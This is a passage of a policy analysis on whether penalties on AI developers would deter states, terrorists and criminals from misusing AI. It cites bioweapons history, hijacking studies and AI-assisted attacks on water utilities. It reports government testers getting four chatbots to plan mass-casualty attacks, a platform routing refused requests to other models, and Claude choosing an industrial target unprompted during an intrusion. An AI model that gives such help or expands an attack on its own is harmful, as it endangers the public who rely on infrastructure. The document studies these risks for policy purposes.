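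Open-weight models trail closed ones by seven months at orchestrating attacks, according to Microsoft figures reported by Help Net Security. If the gap stays the same, a state that loses access to the best hosted model would have to wait about seven months for a downloadable one that is equally good at this task. Defenders could use that time for repairs, but even perfect enforcement against hosted misuse would only delay the state's access, unless the law also slowed open-weight developers, many of whom are in China.

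### Charging the attackers themselves

The United States has charged state hackers themselves, which is a more direct threat than punishing developers. In May 2014, in the country's first criminal case of this kind, prosecutors accused five Chinese army officers of hacking into American companies. None of the five has stood trial.

The legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Robert Williams argued in *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy* (2018) that Chinese theft had continued, that almost no defendants had come before a court, and that charges without stronger action could make the United States look weak. Garrett Hinck and Tim Maurer replied to this kind of criticism in *Persistent Enforcement* (2020), arguing that critics expect too much deterrence from the charges and overlook other benefits. An indictment sets out evidence of who was responsible, helps allies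 act together, prepares the way for sanctions and makes travel risky for the accused.

China's conduct after the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014 offers some evidence for both sides. In September 2015, under threat of American sanctions, President Xi Jinping agreed with President Obama that neither government would hack companies to steal secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye reported the next year that intrusions by suspected Chinese groups had been falling since mid-2014. China was also reorganising its army at the time, which may explain some of the fall. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. The charges may have contributed to a temporary improvement, but we cannot separate their effect from that of the threatened sanctions.

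Later cases mostly support Goldsmith and Williams on deterrence. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over attacks that included power cuts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. According to the security company Mandiant, the same unit cut power there again in October 2022. Russia was by then fighting a full-scale war, and the indictment was unlikely to matter much to officers under orders to help win it.

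Criminal charges have worked better against people who live or travel where police can arrest them. Karim Baratov, a Canadian, broke into email accounts for Russian intelligence officers. Canadian police arrested him in 2017 and an American judge sentenced him to five years in prison, while the officers stayed in Russia. Belgian police arrested Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, in 2018 over a plot to steal aviation technology. An American court sentenced him to 20 years, but he went home in a prisoner exchange in 2024. A state can sometimes bargain for its officers' release, but a contractor has less reason to expect this. The threat of prison may therefore deter private suppliers who help a state obtain AI more than it deters the state's own hackers.

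### Biological weapons and the treaty against them

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce, acquire or keep biological weapons. Article IV requires each government to "prohibit and prevent" the same activities on its territory. The American statute, 18 U.S.C. 175, implements this requirement, and Russia's criminal code also forbids the development of weapons of mass destruction that treaties ban.

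The convention has no inspectors. Members spent years negotiating a system of declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and could expose commercial and defence secrets. In 2022, members set up a working group that could take up verification again. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia, China, the United States, Britain and France each have a veto.

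The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly enlarged its weapons programme. It created Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to do civilian work, and the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 a leak from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military had caused the deaths in Sverdlovsk.

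Most Biopreparat researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science, according to a note in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which cites Ken Alibek, a senior official who defected in 1992. Some learned the real purpose only after promotion to an inner circle. Such secrecy defeats a criminal law even if someone is willing to enforce it. Researchers outside the circle lacked the knowledge that a statute such as section 175 requires, and those inside it had the state's protection.

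The US State Department's 2025 compliance report assesses that Russia and North Korea, both members of the Biological Weapons Convention, are violating it by running offensive weapons programmes. Both governments deny this. The department published little of its evidence, and American intelligence was badly wrong about Iraq's biological weapons in 2003, so the assessment deserves some caution. If it is right, neither the convention nor the laws it requires have stopped these two governments from pursuing biological weapons.

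A state weapons programme already has specialists and laboratories, and it does not need a company's permission to use AI. Some scientists at state institutions still want American models. In May 2026 Anthropic blocked requests for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more harmful. The application described civilian researchers, but the work would take place at a military institute. Anthropic traced the requests to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access from countries where the company offers no service. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and similar research can contribute to vaccines.

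Anthropic banned the platform's accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks behind it. The operator was back "within days", and the platform sent other companies' models the requests that Claude would refuse, a clear case of displacement. Safeguards were more effective in another case, where they confined a researcher working on a dangerous virus to Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judged that these gave him limited help, mainly clerical assistance with planning and data.

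Companies currently decide for themselves which of these requests to refuse. In WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun told the Associated Press that companies are having to make "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. Legislators could make some of those judgments instead. But if developers risked prison for helping a scientist with harmful aims, they would have good reason to refuse many legitimate requests too.

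### What may restrain states

A state has more to fear from other states than from a foreign court. Its victims can impose sanctions, expel its diplomats, attack its networks or go to war. Fear of retaliation may be one reason why, outside wars, states spy on each other's infrastructure far more often than they disable it. This is hard to prove, since a government may also hold back because it has nothing to gain from an attack.

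A government must know who attacked it before it can retaliate. AI makes attackers harder to identify in one way. Investigators used to treat a very skilful operation as a sign that a state was behind it, but Anthropic warns that they can no longer rely on this, because individuals with AI now run campaigns that once needed many experts. A biological attack can be even harder to attribute because it may look like a natural outbreak.

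Hosted models also give investigators evidence they would not otherwise have. Anthropic could see a suspected Russian espionage group planning operations against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and its attribution agreed with public reporting about a group known as Midnight Blizzard. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, Anthropic would have seen nothing. A penalty that drives states away from hosted models could leave the victims of state attacks with less warning. This is a reason to let developers briefly watch a suspicious account, with the authorities' knowledge, before acting against it, although the delay would be hard to defend if the user did serious damage in the meantime.

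Governments also have to consider the danger to their own people. The NotPetya malware, which the United States and Britain blame on Russia's military, spread from Ukraine in 2017 to companies around the world, including the Russian oil company Rosneft. A contagious disease could likewise spread back to the country that released it. This danger probably restrains the use of such weapons more than their development. The Soviet programme continued for years after the deaths in Sverdlovsk. The danger is also much smaller with an agent that does not spread from person to person.

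Agreements can also restrain development if states can check that the others are complying. Inspectors for the Chemical Weapons Convention confirmed in 2023 that its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. But inspection has limits. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and the inspectors' organisation later found that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons again.

An agreement on AI would be harder to verify in some respects. Inspectors may be able to find a data centre large enough to train a frontier model, but a state can adapt an existing model for attacks in an ordinary office. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, has warned that governments might find it harder to agree on AI than they did on nuclear weapons during the Cold War, Khaama Press reports. If they did agree, each would need criminal penalties to make its own companies comply, much as Article IV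 of the Biological Weapons Convention requires, but inspectors would still have to check the governments.

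## Whether penalties on developers reach terrorists, criminals and insiders

Few terrorists or criminals can train a frontier model, so most who want AI have to use a model that a developer has supplied. A penalty on developers should therefore affect them more than it affects a state with its own laboratories. The difference depends on whether the attacker fears punishment, needs AI, and could get it elsewhere. The table gives typical answers.

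| Attacker | Fears punishment? | Needs AI? | Could get it elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist group | Often little, especially members willing to die | Rarely for guns or bombs; perhaps for attacks that require specialists | Usually, if one member can run an open-weight model |
| Lone attacker | Varies; some expect to die | Rarely for a simple attack; more for a complicated one | Yes, but he may not know how or may not bother |
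| Criminal gang | Yes, if police can reach it | Not for established crimes, though AI makes them cheaper | Easily, often by paying |
| Insider at an AI developer | Usually a great deal | No; the model is what he steals or leaks | He is the source |
| Insider at the target | Yes, unless he expects to stay anonymous | Little, because he already has access | Usually |

### Airline hijackings

The best evidence on deterring terrorists comes from airline hijackings, because governments introduced several measures against them and kept records of what followed. For *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) collected 1,101 attempts from 1931 to 2003. They had enough detail to analyse 826 of them, the last in 1985. They classed a hijacking as terrorist if the hijackers made political, economic, religious or social demands. Most other hijackers wanted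 money, passage to Cuba or asylum.

They used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how a change in circumstances affects the hazard, roughly the rate at which new attempts occur. A coefficient of −0.996, for example, multiplies the hazard by e^(−0.996), or about 0.37, a fall of 63%.

Three measures took effect within about a month in early 1973. American airports installed metal detectors, regulators required police at passenger checkpoints, and the United States and Cuba agreed to prosecute hijackers or send them back. The table gives the estimated effect of all three together, as percentages calculated from the study's coefficients and standard errors.

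| | Non-terrorist hijackings | Terrorist hijackings |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts analysed | 700 | 123 |
| Coefficient (standard error) | −0.996 (0.184) | −0.644 (0.410) |
| Change in the hazard | 63% fall | 47% fall |
| 95% confidence interval | 47% to 74% fall | Between a 76% fall and a 17% rise |

Dugan and colleagues concluded that the measures reduced non-terrorist hijackings but not terrorist ones. This is thin evidence that terrorists cannot be deterred, though people sometimes cite it as proof. The estimated fall in terrorist hijackings was also large, and it narrowly missed statistical significance in a small sample. The researchers call the difference between the two groups weak support for their hypothesis, and chance could easily have produced it.

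The study also includes a fairly clean test of punishment. In October 1970 Cuba made hijacking a crime, and the risk of hijackings to Cuba fell by about a third. Many of these hijackers wanted to live in Cuba, so the prospect of prison there took away much of what they hoped to gain. The law had no measurable effect on hijackings by terrorists.

The estimated chance that a hijacking of a flight from an American airport would succeed also fell, from 30% to 5%, after the 1973 measures. That may have discouraged other people, because Dugan and colleagues found that new attempts became more frequent after several successes close together. They found no such pattern among terrorists, who may count publicity as a success even if they are arrested. The study used the official American definition of success, under which the attacks of 11 September 2001 would count as failures.

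Some terrorists changed their methods after airports installed metal detectors. In 1993 the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that hijackings fell after the detectors were introduced, while other kinds of hostage-taking increased.

### Northern Ireland

Harsh measures can also provoke more violence. LaFree, Dugan and Korte (2009), in *The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland*, applied the same statistical method to six British measures against republican groups between 1969 and 1992. According to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, an American group that publicises criminological research, a higher risk of attacks followed three of the measures:

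- internment, under which the authorities detained nearly 2,000 suspects
- a policy of treating convicted terrorists as ordinary criminals and giving the local police responsibility for security
- the killing of three members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) in Gibraltar

Two other measures had no clear effect. Only Operation Motorman, which involved more than 30,000 troops in 1972, preceded a significant fall in the risk of attacks. LaFree and colleagues count it as support for deterrence, but it may have worked largely by denial, since the army took back districts of Belfast and Londonderry where the IRA had operated freely.

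Comparing attacks before and after a measure cannot prove what caused a change, because governments choose when to act, often in response to violence that is already changing. The results still give reason to doubt that heavier threats against terrorists would achieve much, but they give less reason to doubt penalties on AI developers. Internment angered the communities from which the IRA recruited, whereas imprisoning a software executive in California seems very unlikely to win a terrorist group recruits.

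### Why denial can work where threats fail

Dugan and colleagues set out the choice facing a potential hijacker in a simple rule. He is more likely to attack when:

chance of success × benefit > chance of failure × cost

Suppose an attacker values success at 100 and would lose 50 if he failed. With a 50% chance of success, his expected gain is 50 and his expected loss is 25, so he attacks. If better defences cut his chance to 30%, his expected gain falls to 30 and his expected loss rises to 35, so he gives up. A longer prison sentence could also have deterred him by increasing what he would lose if he failed.

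Now suppose the attacker doesn't care whether he lives or goes to prison. He has nothing to lose, whatever the sentence, so by this rule he attacks however small his chance of success. Better defences won't discourage him either, but they still make him more likely to fail, so denial can protect the victims even when deterrence doesn't work.

Denial can also discourage attackers who are willing to die, if they have only one chance to attack. A small group with one trained team will not want to waste that team on a plan that will probably fail. The group may choose a simpler attack instead, which could kill fewer people, though simple attacks with guns and vehicles have killed many.

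Penalties on developers can help only by leading developers to withhold help that attackers could use. These precautions lower an attacker's chance of success only if the model would have given him something he lacked.

### What limited Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had more money and people than almost any other terrorist group that has sought biological weapons. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalypse and then tried to bring it about. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek writes that the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Bleek worked on the early research for *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a Center for a New American Security (CNAS) study that drew on interviews and letters with the cult's former leaders. Aum's biological attacks do not appear to have harmed anyone.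 Its later nerve gas attacks, in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed 20 people, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

Lack of practical skill was one of the main obstacles to the cult's biological programme. The man in charge had a scientific education but little experience of this kind of work. Bleek emphasises tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by doing something and find hard to write down. He also thinks the cult would probably have failed at a later stage even if it had solved its first problems.

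The cult's programmes also suffered because Asahara's closest followers ran them and exaggerated their progress to please him. Asahara eventually decided that Americans had exaggerated the danger of biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

An AI model might have given the cult's scientists some of the advice they lacked, but not years of practice, and it would have been little use to a leader whose followers hid their failures from him. Researchers have only begun to measure how far a model can make up for missing laboratory skill. A group as rich as Aum could also have run an open-weight model itself, so a law that made hosted models safer might have done little to keep such advice from it.

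The threat of punishment did little to restrain Aum's inner circle. Its members had already committed murder, for which Japan has the death penalty, and Bleek suggests that their earlier crimes made it harder for them to leave. But the cult did fear discovery. When police arrested three of its leaders in 1990 over a fraudulent land purchase, it expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. Danzig's team called the police's pursuit of Aum "remarkably lax", yet even occasional police action led the cult to shelve its weapons programmes several times. It restarted them each time, so the police only delayed its work.

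### The anthrax letters and other insiders

In 2001, letters containing anthrax sent to American politicians and news organisations killed five people and made 17 others ill. After an investigation of more than eight years, the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Announce Formal Conclusion of Investigation* stated that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an army laboratory, had planned and carried out the attacks alone. Ivins had died by suicide in 2008 while prosecutors were preparing a case against him, so no court tested the evidence.

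Part of that evidence is open to doubt. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) describes a review, requested by the FBI, which found that the anthrax in the letters shared genetic features with a flask at Ivins's laboratory. This was consistent with the FBI's account, but the reviewers thought that the FBI had not fully explored other explanations and that the science alone could not settle where the anthrax came from. They did not judge whether Ivins was guilty. The Department of Justice's *FBI and Justice Department Response to NAS Review of Scientific Approaches* replied that the case had never depended on science alone, and pointed to more than 10,000 interviews and other police work. Federal Times' *FBI closes file on anthrax mailings; says Ivins acted alone* (2010) recounts some of the non-scientific evidence, including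 that Ivins had spent unusually long alone in the laboratory at night and at weekends just before the letters were posted.

If the FBI is right, the attacker had decades of experience, a well-equipped laboratory and a legitimate reason to be there, all of which Aum lacked. He didn't need an AI model, so a penalty on developers would have done nothing to stop him, though supervision inside the laboratory might have helped.

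Insiders at AI companies are probably easier to deter, because they usually have a good salary, a career and a known address, and they can expect investigators to look at the people who had access. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison. Making it a crime to develop a banned model would add little to the penalties already facing someone who steals files for money or for a foreign state. It could matter more to an employee who publishes weights out of conviction and does not consider it theft, though such a person may also be more willing to go to prison.

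### How attackers have used AI

Several people who carried out or planned violent attacks in 2025 and 2026 had used chatbots. A chat log does not prove that the chatbot made an attacker more capable. He may have used it to look up something he could have found in a few minutes with a search engine, or to discuss a plan he had already made.

Matthew Livelsberger, a serving American special forces soldier, blew up a truck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. Police said he asked ChatGPT about explosives, and OpenAI replied that the answers repeated public information and included warnings. He had military training, so he might well have carried out the attack without those answers. Court papers allege that Guy Bartkus, who bombed a fertility clinic in California that May, also asked an AI program about explosives, and that another man sent him large quantities of material, which a chatbot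 could not have supplied.

*“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), opens with a teenager arrested in Montreal in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police allege that he used AI in his "potential planning", but the details are not yet public.

The evidence that AI makes attackers more capable is stronger for computer crime. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. It also described a man in Britain who sold ransomware for $400 to $1,200 although he seemed unable to write or repair the important parts without Claude. The first case suggests that AI let one person do the work of several. The second is closer to proof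 that a model gave someone a new ability, though it relies on the company's own judgment of what he could do without Claude.

These cases are a biased sample, because investigators can get records of conversations with hosted models far more easily than with open-weight ones. This partly explains why attackers appear to prefer well-known chatbots.

Those records can sometimes prevent an attack. *Az FBI szólt a magyar rendőrségnek, hogy egy 16 éves győri fiú* (2026), from the Hungarian news site 444, reports that an American AI company told the FBI in September about a user who was writing about weapons and about attacks on groups and individuals. The FBI told the Hungarian police, who detained a 16-year-old boy in Győr and seized his phone and computer. We cannot know whether he would have attacked anyone.

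In June 2025, OpenAI banned the account of a person who later became the suspect in a February 2026 mass shooting in British Columbia. It banned the account because of violent messages, but did not tell the police because it did not think the messages showed a credible and imminent plan. A threat of prosecution might make companies report users more readily. But they might then also report thousands of harmless people, including novelists and angry teenagers, and the police would have to work out which users were dangerous.

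### The case for a small barrier

The best argument for penalties on developers concerns attackers with few skills. Someone who asks a famous chatbot for help with a crime, on an account that investigators can trace, is probably not choosing his tools carefully. If it refuses, he may not look for another model, learn to install it and check whether its answers are reliable. He may lose interest, or the delay may give his family or the police time to notice. The same refusal would be only a minor inconvenience to a skilled gang.

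Existing safeguards could also be stronger. Meyer (2026) reports in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* that investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, posed as ordinary users and got help with attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The test could not establish that a novice would have been able to carry out the plans, but it exposed weak safeguards at four of the richest developers. A penalty could plausibly lead them to block more attackers, which would raise *r* in the earlier formula.

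A penalty would have to target the right failure. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act was meant mainly to prevent loss of control, and a chatbot that helps someone plan a shooting or an ordinary bombing has none of the traits it forbids. The bill therefore would not directly address most of the violent cases above. Italy's planned offence of neglecting security measures would fit them better if the government defines those measures to include safeguards against misuse.

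### The reply from open-weight substitutes

The history of car theft suggests that a small barrier works when thieves can't easily find a target without it. West Germany required steering locks on all cars in the early 1960s, and thefts fell sharply. Britain required them only on new cars from 1971, so thieves could still find plenty of cars without one. Home Office researchers led by Pat Mayhew found that thieves in London took fewer new cars but more old ones.

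A law that improves only hosted models resembles the British rule, because open-weight models remain available without the developer's safeguards. Running one takes some technical knowledge, and it may be some months behind the best hosted models, but neither disadvantage matters much to an attacker who only needs ordinary advice. Free applications have also made it much easier to run smaller models on a home computer, and some websites run open-weight models so users don't have to install anything.

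Criminals already use freely available AI tools. On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned that attackers were using an open-source program to automate several stages of computer attacks, according to *Федерални агенти на САЩ са получили помощ от водещите AI чатботове* (2026) on the Bulgarian news site Actualno. The targets included energy, healthcare and government organisations, and the attackers could go from first contact with a system to privileged access in less than three hours. Such a program usually needs a separate AI model to direct it, and if that model is hosted, its developer can still interrupt the attack.

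In the earlier example of lone attackers, half of those whom developers blocked succeeded by another route (*d* = 0.5), and the law prevented 9% of attacks. If only a fifth succeeded by another route, because most gave up after a refusal, the law would prevent 14.4%. If simple open-weight tools let four-fifths succeed, it would prevent 3.6%. These figures are illustrative, but *d* is likely to rise as substitutes become easier to use.

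Legislators could reduce the number of substitutes by applying the same duties to websites that run open-weight models for the public. Like the developer of a hosted model, the operators of these websites can see what users ask and refuse requests. The American bill might already cover some of them, since it would forbid deploying a banned model as well as developing one. Regulating these websites would make it harder for a careless attacker to find a model that helps him, although he could still use a website in another country or download a copy.

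## Attacks on infrastructure: what AI adds and where they can be stopped

An attacker with a capable AI model still has to take several steps to cause a power cut or empty a water tower. A utility can stop him at any of them, whichever model he uses and whoever built it.

### From an office computer to a pump

Utilities run two kinds of computer system. Office computers handle email, bills and staff records, while operational technology controls physical equipment such as pumps, valves and generators. A typical attack has five stages:

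1. Finding a target. The attacker looks for an organisation with a weakness he can use, such as out-of-date software.
2. Getting in. He enters the office network, often through an employee's account.
3. Crossing over. He finds a way from the office network to the operational technology.
4. Understanding the process. He works out what the equipment does and what would disrupt it.
5. Disruption. He interferes with the equipment for long enough to matter, despite safety devices and the people on duty.

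The office network is usually easier to enter than operational technology because employees have to receive messages from strangers. Most organisations also use the same few office programs, so an attacker can try one method on thousands of targets. Operational technology differs from plant to plant, and well-run utilities keep it separate from the office network. But its devices are often old and poorly protected because operators can seldom shut down a plant to install updates.

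Even an attacker who reaches the equipment may not know how to damage it. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky think many recent attempts on industrial systems look "timid, lazy, or clumsy", according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026). The Russian hackers who cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015 had spent months inside the electricity companies' networks. Staff operated switches by hand to restore power within hours.

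Some utilities connect their controllers directly to the internet, so an attacker can reach them without going through the office network. An attacker may also be able to disrupt service without reaching the operational technology. In 2021 criminals infected the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, which then shut down its own pipeline for five days as a precaution.

Multiplying the chances of completing each stage shows how AI and better defences change an attacker's overall chance of success. To use invented numbers, if he has an 80% chance of finding a target, then 50% of getting in, 20% of crossing over, 25% of understanding the process and 50% of disrupting it, his overall chance is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 1%. If AI doubles his chances of crossing over and of understanding the process, his overall chance rises to 4%. If the utility then separates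 its networks better and cuts his chance of crossing over from 40% to 10%, his overall chance falls back to 1%.

### What tests of AI models have measured

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, uses two simulated networks to test whether models can carry out whole attacks. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's office network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish in April 2026, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

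A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 11% to 60%, and six with about 31% to 83%, so the newer version may be less of an improvement than it seems.

AISI's other network, "Cooling Tower", includes operational technology. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April because it got stuck on the ordinary computers, so the test showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. In May the newer version completed it in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so.

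These simulations leave out much of what protects a real organisation. The model starts each attack with access to the network. Nobody is watching for intruders, and the model loses nothing by doing something that would set off an alarm, whereas a real intruder may be thrown out and lose weeks of work. AISI therefore says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. But many small utilities have nobody watching their networks either, so the simulations may be more realistic for them than for a large power company.

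AISI also estimates how long a computer-attack task models can complete 80% of the time, measured by the time an expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend predicted. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that the latest models are in line with long-term trends, though one of its main examples is a test of general software engineering rather than computer attacks. On either view, models are improving much faster than water utilities replace their equipment.

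The American contractor Booz Allen tested models in a laboratory more like a real plant, with hundreds of devices, real controllers and separated networks. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), the models achieved all eight objectives, including taking control of a robotic arm and moving it. In one run, a model went from the network's outer boundary to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. Firewalls and other defences slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, but the models often found another route. They mostly exploited ordinary weaknesses, such as default passwords, that a skilled engineer could also have used.

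Booz Allen's results show that models can do these things in at least one realistic setting, but not how often a model would succeed elsewhere. The company sells cybersecurity services, and people at the laboratory had to approve any physical action before the model took it.

The security company Frenos instead tested whether AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the three best commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts. The best non-American open-weight model did so in 36.2% of attempts, and the best American one in 5.2%. Frenos gave the models information about the systems. The models sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they did not have. The study did not show that a model could choose a target and attack it without human direction.

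Frenos's figures suggest that an attacker who lost access to the best hosted models would be worse off, which gives some support to penalties that make developers more careful. But hosted models may not keep their advantage. AISI reported in July 2026 that open-weight models had moved closer to the frontier in computer attacks since 2025, when they were six to ten months behind. It could not say whether they would also match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

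In September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. "Critical" describes the severity of the capability and does not mean that anyone has seen Astra shut down a power grid. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, prosecutors could use such a label as evidence, as they could a bad test result.

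### Attacks on real utilities

In the best-known recent cases, the strongest evidence of AI and the worst physical effects come from different attacks.

| Case | Physical effect | Evidence that attackers used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Volt Typhoon in American utilities, public since 2023 | None known | None; the intrusions began before capable models existed |
| Polish energy sites, December 2025 | Loss of remote control at wind and solar farms, but no power cut | Suspected in one program, used on a manufacturer |
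| Mexican water utility, January 2026 | None | Strong, because investigators recovered the attacker's files |
| American water utilities, July 2026 | Loss of pressure and flooding | None published |
| American industrial controllers, August 2026 | None reported | American agencies say the attackers used AI-generated scripts |

American officials said Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, had broken into the office systems of several kinds of critical infrastructure, including drinking water (Fortune, 2024). Experts believed the group was preparing for attacks in case of war. Hammer, in *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, cites an official finding that by February 2024 the group had been inside American infrastructure networks for at least five years. It therefore got in without today's AI, and no penalty on AI developers could have prevented this.

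On 29 December 2025 hackers attacked more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. They damaged equipment at the farms, which cut off grid operators' remote control but did not stop electricity production. At the heating plant, security software blocked a program meant to destroy data. Investigators suspected Russia but disagreed about which of its hacking groups was responsible. CERT Polska, the national team that responds to computer attacks, suspected that another destructive program, which the attackers used on a manufacturing company, was written partly with a language model.

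The Mexican case is the best evidence of what AI can contribute. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into several government organisations, including a water and drainage utility in the Monterrey area. *AI in the Breach*, a report by the industrial security company Dragos, describes how Claude did most of the technical work at the utility. Within hours after the attacker entered the office network, Claude had identified a server connected to the operational technology as a valuable target, although nobody had told it to look for one. The attempts to log in failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got any further.

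Dragos examined more than 350 files, mostly malicious scripts written by AI, and found that they used publicly known techniques. It concluded that AI had reduced days or weeks of work to hours and had supplied knowledge of industrial systems that the attacker did not seem to have. WaterISAC, through which water utilities share information about threats, agreed in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) that AI was making such attacks easier without introducing new methods "yet". This is evidence that AI helped the attacker, but nobody can say how much, because we do not know what the attacker could have done alone.

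A penalty that pushed developers to monitor their models better might have helped in Mexico. Both companies' models were hosted, as Claude was in the GTG-1002 campaign, so the companies could have interrupted the attacker earlier. But it was the utility's login screen that kept him out of the operational technology.

The American attacks of July 2026 did more damage. A public warning from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), states that utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since 27 July, some involving flooding or loss of pressure. The attackers reached controllers connected directly to the internet and locked the operators out. The warning does not mention AI, and the attackers could have done this without it.

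The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026) reported that American intelligence agencies blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guard for the attacks in Minnesota. A group that experts link to the Guard claimed responsibility. On 27 August, TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* still described the attribution as uncertain. *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, calls Iran the likely culprit but warns that Iranian groups sometimes exaggerate what they have done.

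On 19 August, American agencies warned that hackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers in energy, water, manufacturing and other industries. The agencies did not name the hackers, but judged that they were probably exploring their targets and preparing to disrupt them later (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, 2026). *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) connects the warning with the attacks on water systems, but the FBI had seen only another manufacturer's controllers targeted in those attacks. The scripts are therefore not evidence that AI contributed to the flooding.

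Sabin also describes a reported Iranian-backed attack that shut down a British power plant for four days without affecting the wider electricity supply. Nobody has publicly attributed the British shutdown or the American flooding to AI. This is only weak evidence that the attackers worked without it, because investigators may never learn how the tools were written unless they recover the attackers' files or an AI developer finds their account.

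### What stops an attack at the utility

Many of the useful defences are cheap and familiar. The FBI and EPA advised water utilities to take their controllers off the public internet, use strong passwords and limit which devices can connect. These steps make an attack harder whether the attacker has the best AI model or none. Separate networks also give staff more time to respond, although Booz Allen's tests suggest that fast models could leave so little time that a person or an automatic system would have to act at once.

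If an attacker reaches the equipment, the damage depends partly on whether people can run it without computers. American University's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems and Why Utilities Are So Vulnerable* reports that in Minnesota, where hackers attacked at least 30 water systems, utilities shut down control computers and sent staff to operate equipment by hand. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* describes a plant that restarted from a backup in 90 minutes. Residents never lost water, because the tower usually holds enough for two days. The town of Plymouth disconnected controllers at two water towers and 14 sewer stations and ran those sites manually until it had dealt with the breach.

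A small town can send someone to run each pump by hand, but a large utility may not have enough trained people to do this for weeks. Staff also lose the skill if they never practise. A backup helps only if the attacker has not altered it.

Faster patching would help too, because AI shortens the time between a flaw's announcement and an attack that uses it. Brian Proctor, the head of Frenos, says in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) that "the barrier that used to be expertise is now time". An office can often install a patch overnight, but a water plant may have to test it first and wait for a planned shutdown. Some old controllers no longer receive patches, so the utility has to replace them or cut them off from other networks.

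Legislators could require utilities to take these precautions. This would also be gatekeeper liability, with the operator as the gatekeeper. An attacker who loses access to one AI model can switch to another, but he can't stop a particular town's water without getting past that town's defences. He may still attack a less protected town instead, so the duties work best if they cover every utility.

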